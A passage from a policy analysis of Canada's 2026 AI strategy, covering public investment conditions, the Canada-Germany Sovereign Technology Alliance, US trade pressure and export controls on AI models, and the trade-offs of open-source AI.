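A better defence of the government's stake in Cohere is that Canada has very few companies that build large language models. If the government wants one under Canadian control, it cannot spread its money over dozens of candidates. This argument rests on security more than on profit. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, called the stake a big step toward digital sovereignty. If security is the main reason for the stake, the government should tell taxpayers what they are paying for it, since an investment can improve security and still lose money.

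### Conditions on intellectual property

The lack of conditions on patents is a more serious weakness, because it affects every measure in this part of the strategy. The government could impose conditions that stop short of a ban on foreign sales. The usual defence of having none is that strict rules scare off investors and that most start-ups fail, so their patents are worth little.

Canada could again borrow from Israel, where companies that develop technology with public research grants need permission to move it abroad and may have to repay up to six times the grant. Under the same rule, the battery company in Waterloo could owe as much as $120 million, or 30 percent of the sale price, on its $20 million grant. A repayment of twice the grant would return $40 million, the same as the ordinary public stake, and a company that stayed in Canada or failed would owe nothing.

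Such a rule would also suit the smaller programmes, where it makes no sense for Ottawa to buy shares. The government promised in June to review its innovation programmes and make the path from research to market shorter and clearer. That review would be a good time to add the rule.

### Whether the money will arrive in time

Even well-designed programmes can fail if the money comes too late. Rieger (2026), in *Can Carney execute on the ‘entrepreneur budget’?*, pointed to the government's missed deadlines on other promises to the industry, such as open banking, which it began to study in 2018. The planned merger of BDC, already a bottleneck, with Export Development Canada adds to the risk of delay because it would combine more than 5,000 employees and $120 billion in assets just as the $1.75 billion for venture capital is due to start flowing.

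A start-up with nine months of cash left cannot wait for two federal lenders to merge. If an American investor offers it money in the spring on condition that it relocate, a Canadian fund that opens in the autumn will be too late to help.

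## Alliances with other countries and relations with the United States

American investors can outbid a Canadian fund because they draw on a much larger economy, and American AI companies have a similar advantage over Cohere. The government addresses this disadvantage in the sixth pillar of AI for All. ISED called AI "a game of scale" and proposed that aligned democracies pool their research, skilled people, compute and government purchasing.

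### What countries can gain by pooling

Training a large model costs about the same whether one country uses it or ten. If a model cost $5 billion to train, five countries could pay $1 billion each and all use it. They could also divide up safety testing, provided each accepted the others' results. Pooling saves less on data centres, because every additional user needs more chips and electricity.

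Dividing the benefits is harder, because the partners have to agree whose company trains the model and which country gets the data centre, and every government wants the jobs for its own voters. Canada's government already wants allies to open their purchasing to Canadian companies while it promises to favour Canadian suppliers at home. Under the November terms of the Compute Access Fund, a start-up gets the same 50 percent subsidy whether it rents from a German or an American cloud company.

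Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, suggested that each country develop its own critical digital capabilities while cooperating closely with trusted partners. Governments would still have to decide which capabilities are critical, and many would probably choose the same ones.

### The Sovereign Technology Alliance

Canada's main means of pooling resources with other countries is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which grew out of a partnership with Germany. In December 2025, Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, agreed on a Canada-Germany Digital Alliance covering AI, digital infrastructure, quantum technology and start-ups (Government of Canada, 2025). On 14 February 2026, during the Munich Security Conference, they signed a Joint Declaration of Intent on AI and launched the wider Sovereign Technology Alliance for "trusted partners".

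Canada and Germany's joint declaration on AI commits them to work on secure compute, research and its commercial use, and training, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It also names LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, as a possible subject for cooperation. *Stronger together*, a German account of the partnership, says more directly that its purpose is to make both countries less dependent on the major US technology companies.

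By June the government had expanded its plans for the alliance. Under the strategy, members would use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, gain access to capital and do joint research. They would also adopt similar approaches to safety and shared standards for evaluating AI. If Germany and Canada used the same tests, for example, a company could have its model evaluated once and sell it in both countries. But the strategy includes no budget, schedule or membership rules for the alliance.

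Germany and Canada appear to be the alliance's only members so far. Solomon spoke in Berlin in early November at a session called "Building a Sovereign Technology Alliance" and met ministers from France and the Netherlands as well as Switzerland's federal chancellor. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) announced no new member.

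On 16 September, however, Canada and Germany jointly promised the non-profit LawZero up to $300 million, according to LawZero (2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The maximum, part of which Germany is paying, is six times the new money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

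Safety research is a sensible place for Canada and Germany to start working together, because both can use a published method without taking anything from each other. Cooperating on a commercial model would be harder. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha may test whether they can do it, since both governments support the combined company and will want a say in where it expands.

Canada and Germany also cooperate outside AI software. They planned to launch a joint call for quantum technology projects in January 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), and in June they announced a partnership on semiconductor supply chains.

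### Treaties, funded projects and statements of intent

Canada's other AI agreements vary widely in what they require. The table sorts the clearest examples.

| Type | Agreement | Partner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Digital trade agreement | European Union | Negotiations concluded in October 2026, not yet in force |
| Binding | Membership of the European supercomputer programme | European Union | Participation secured in October 2026 |
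| Funded | Support for LawZero | Germany | Up to $300 million promised |
| Funded | Research on AI alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend | United Kingdom | Joint investment announced in July 2025 |
| Intent | Joint declaration on AI | Germany | Signed in February 2026 |
| Intent | Joint statement on sovereign technology and AI | Norway | Issued after a meeting in February 2026 |
| Intent | Mutual recognition of AI safety assessments | European Union | A commitment to work toward it |

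The German declaration was a statement of intent that neither country could have enforced in court. But it mentioned LawZero as a possibility, and the money followed seven months later.

The most substantial commitments came from the summit between Canada and the European Union in Montréal on 30 October. The digital trade agreement should make it easier to sell services across the Atlantic, for example by removing conflicting rules on electronic contracts and invoices. It also preserves each side's right to regulate its own digital economy. Trade in digital services between the two was worth almost €20 billion in 2025, according to *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026).

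Scott found that only three of the summit's many technology announcements had moved beyond the proposal stage: the trade agreement, the supercomputer programme and a pact between competition authorities. Plans for shared AI infrastructure and new undersea internet cables were still proposals. He estimated that an alternative to American technology could require tens of billions in investment, along with common standards that each country might struggle to write into its own law.

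The government has given different counts of its AI partnerships. In the strategy, it counts 11 among 20 economic and defence partnerships signed in the past year. The Prime Minister's Office lists 12 partners since March 2025. Seven are European: the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Norway, Finland and the European Union. The others are India, Australia and three Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates).

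The difference may come from counting agreements in one document and partners in the other. Canada has a three-way technology partnership with Australia and India, so those two partners could count as one agreement. The dates also differ slightly. The strategy's description of Canada's partners includes France and Japan but omits Spain and Sweden. The prime minister's list covers "agreements and joint statements", so the total is a poor measure of how much anyone has promised to do.

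### Democratic values and the Gulf states

The government presents these partnerships as a way to spread Canadian values. ISED wrote that they would help "openness, democratic accountability, and rules-based cooperation" shape future AI systems. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), the two ministers affirmed their commitment to democracy, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of Indigenous peoples.

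The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia do not fit it, because all three are monarchies where voters cannot replace the government. Canada has already had this problem with Saudi Arabia, which expelled the Canadian ambassador in 2018 after Ottawa called for the release of jailed activists. The two countries restored full diplomatic relations only in 2023.

The government's case for the Gulf partnerships is mainly economic. According to the strategy, the UAE is investing sovereign wealth in Canadian data infrastructure and AI projects, and Qatar offers Canadian companies access to Gulf markets. Saudi Arabia is cooperating on technology through a relaunched economic commission. Canada needs the money because private investors would have to pay for nearly all of its planned data centres, and Gulf funds are among the few that can invest on that scale. Their money also makes Canada less dependent on American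 investors.

This is a reasonable case for accepting investment, but it has little to do with democratic accountability. Gulf ownership could also weaken Canadian control over the data centres unless contracts limited the investors' rights. Exports raise a different problem, because a Canadian system that sorts documents for a bank could also sort messages for a security service. The strategy's chapter on alliances sets no human rights conditions for these partnerships.

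The claim about values is therefore accurate for the Sovereign Technology Alliance, whose two known members are democracies, and for most of the other partners. The government could defend its policy more honestly if it shared models, sensitive data and safety tests with democracies and treated the Gulf states as investors and customers.

### How American pressure has affected Canadian policy

The United States has more influence over Canadian AI policy than any of these partners, because it buys most of Canada's exports. In July 2026 it blocked the renewal of CUSMA, the North American trade agreement. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said Washington was worried that China could use Canada as a back door into the American market (Global News, *U.S. flags concerns over Canada’s ties to China*, 2026).

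Digital policy is a regular part of the dispute. Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, said the United States regards rules for large technology companies as discriminatory. He told Karadeglija (2026), in *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks*, that it is difficult to write rules that avoid this charge because so many of those companies are American.

Canada has given way on some policies and held firm on others.

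| Canadian policy | American pressure | What Canada did |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax on large technology companies | Trump's threat to suspend trade talks, June 2025 | Dropped the tax within days |
| Payments that foreign streaming services must make to support Canadian content | Long-running trade complaint | Announced in June 2026 that it would dismantle the requirement |
| Cloud services under Canadian control | Listed as a trade barrier in early 2026 | Kept the plan |
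| Online safety and privacy bills | Objections to regulation of American companies | Introduced both bills in June 2026 |
| Rules that make Canadian content easier to find online | Demand in the trade talks, August 2026 | Refused |

The digital services tax is the clearest case of American pressure changing a policy, because the reversal came so soon after the threat. The timing is less conclusive for the streaming payments, but Geist counts both as concessions in *Culture Off the Table* (2026). He thinks the government has become willing to give up payments from foreign companies but not its power to regulate how they distribute and promote culture.

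That distinction also applies to the AI bills, C-34 and C-36, which impose obligations and penalties on American companies but no special tax. The government has continued to advance C-34 since the trade talks failed. Still, the bills could become the next target. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, trade lawyer Barry Appleton notes that online safety rules fall into a category the US Trade Representative plans to investigate. He also sees tension between the strategy's promise to evaluate AI models and CUSMA's rules on data and intellectual property.

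How serious that tension is depends on what evaluators can demand. CUSMA generally prevents a government from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition of sale, although it lets regulators see the code for a specific investigation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute tests public models or works with a company's consent, so its work should not conflict with this rule. A law that required every developer to hand over its code before a release would be much easier to challenge.

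The sovereign cloud is the best example of Canada resisting pressure on AI itself. According to Policy Options (2026), the complaint in the American trade report closely followed the wording of an earlier filing by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents companies such as Amazon and Google. The similarity does not prove that the lobby group persuaded the American government. Despite the complaint, Canada made control over computing infrastructure a central part of AI for All two months after the report, and in November it raised the subsidy for customers of Canadian-owned cloud providers.

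American pressure may also have influenced Solomon's decision not to bring AIDA back. The CCIA strongly opposed the AI and privacy rules in Bill C-27, according to The Wire Report (2025). But the bill also had domestic critics, and Solomon had his own doubts about regulating alone, so it is impossible to say how much the American objections mattered.

### The trade talks of August 2026

Canada came close to accepting wider limits on its digital policy. On 18 August Greer announced that a trade deal would include "digital trade alignment". Vass Bednar, head of the Canadian Shield Institute, told The Logic that this was "categorically the opposite of digital sovereignty". Geist expected the alignment to mean formal promises not to restore the digital services tax or the streaming payments, both of which Canada had already given up.

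The talks collapsed on the night of 21 August. In the last hours, negotiators clashed over Canadian rules promoting French-language films and shows online, and over American demands to set Canada's steel tariffs on other countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Carney called the last-minute changes to the American terms "unfair" and "uneconomic". The next day, American tariffs of 50 percent took effect on goods including alcohol, dairy products and furniture (S&P Global, *US, Canada trade talks collapse as 50% tariffs take effect*, 2026). Canada promised to retaliate dollar for dollar.

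Refusing therefore had serious consequences for Canada, but AI was not the main reason it refused. Geist found that digital alignment did not seem to be a major point of disagreement, and that the two sides had apparently agreed on the main outlines. If Washington had dropped its late demands on culture and steel, Canada might have signed a deal that also restricted its choices on AI. The text never became public, so nobody outside the talks can tell how far the restrictions would have gone.

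Yves-François Blanchet, the leader of the Bloc Québécois, has since called on Carney to bring back the digital services tax and the streaming payments, according to *Culture change* (Collins, 2026). In October Verheul predicted that the United States would not drop its digital complaints, and advised Canada to work with allies that have similar interests. The agreement with the European Union, eleven days later, partly does this. It gives Canadian companies another market with compatible rules, but it cannot protect Canada from American tariffs.

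### Dependence on American models

Washington can also restrict access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026, eight days after Carney launched AI for All, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, cited the episode when he warned that Europe risked "total irrelevance" without technology of its own (AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026)). Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells an alternative to American models, but the withdrawal showed that the risk of losing access was real.

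A Canadian hospital that had built its triage system on one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch to a weaker model for almost three weeks, and test it before using it with patients. A data centre in Canada would have helped only if the hospital had the right to run the withdrawn model there. The hospital could prepare by keeping a second, tested model ready, which costs far less than developing a Canadian equivalent of the best American systems.

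Geist (2026) described the US government as the "effective gatekeeper" of the most advanced AI and warned that Canada could end up in a second tier. He proposed that Canada align its digital rules with American ones and ask in return for a guarantee that its companies and public agencies would get access under the same security requirements as their American counterparts. Such a guarantee would be valuable, especially for defending computer systems. But Canada would depend on the US government to keep its word, and Carney ended the August talks partly because he doubted that any deal would be reliable.

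### Open-source AI as an alternative

The strategy also supports open-source AI, which offers some independence without a treaty. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Some also publish their code and training data. If a hospital kept a copy of an open model on its own computers, no foreign government could switch the model off. The hospital could also adapt the model to its own records without sending them to an outside company.

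ISED lists further advantages, including lower costs, more competition and easier outside scrutiny. The government promised to lead an international effort to fund open-source AI in the public interest and to create an inventory and shared library of tools for researchers, small companies and non-profits. It gave no budget or date for either. The library could be the more useful of the two if it included test results, because a small charity can download a model in minutes but may have no way to judge whether it is safe.

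The main security objection to open models is that a developer cannot recall them after release. The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous user or add a safeguard after discovering a problem. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep using the old version, and a skilled user can often train away its refusals to help with an attack. Anthropic could limit Claude Mythos to selected organizations only because it kept the weights private. If it had published them, criminals could have used the model to find weaknesses in hospital systems before the hospitals fixed them.

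An open model that summarizes documents or translates between English and French adds little to what criminals can already do, and defenders benefit from open tools too. The risk grows with a model's abilities, so the government needs a way to decide which models are too dangerous to release openly. The strategy promises "responsible adoption" and tools that are "secure", but its section on open-source AI describes only the benefits and proposes no way to make that decision. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could assess models before they enter the shared library, but it would have no power to stop a developer from publishing them elsewhere.

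Open models can also bring a different kind of foreign dependence. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest, and a Canadian agency that used one would still rely on its developer for updates. The agency could keep its existing copy but might not detect a hidden weakness in the model. Using Chinese models in federal systems could also add to Washington's complaints about Canada's ties to China. Canada and Germany could avoid these problems by funding their own open model, which would give the Sovereign Technology Alliance a practical use for its members' pooled money.
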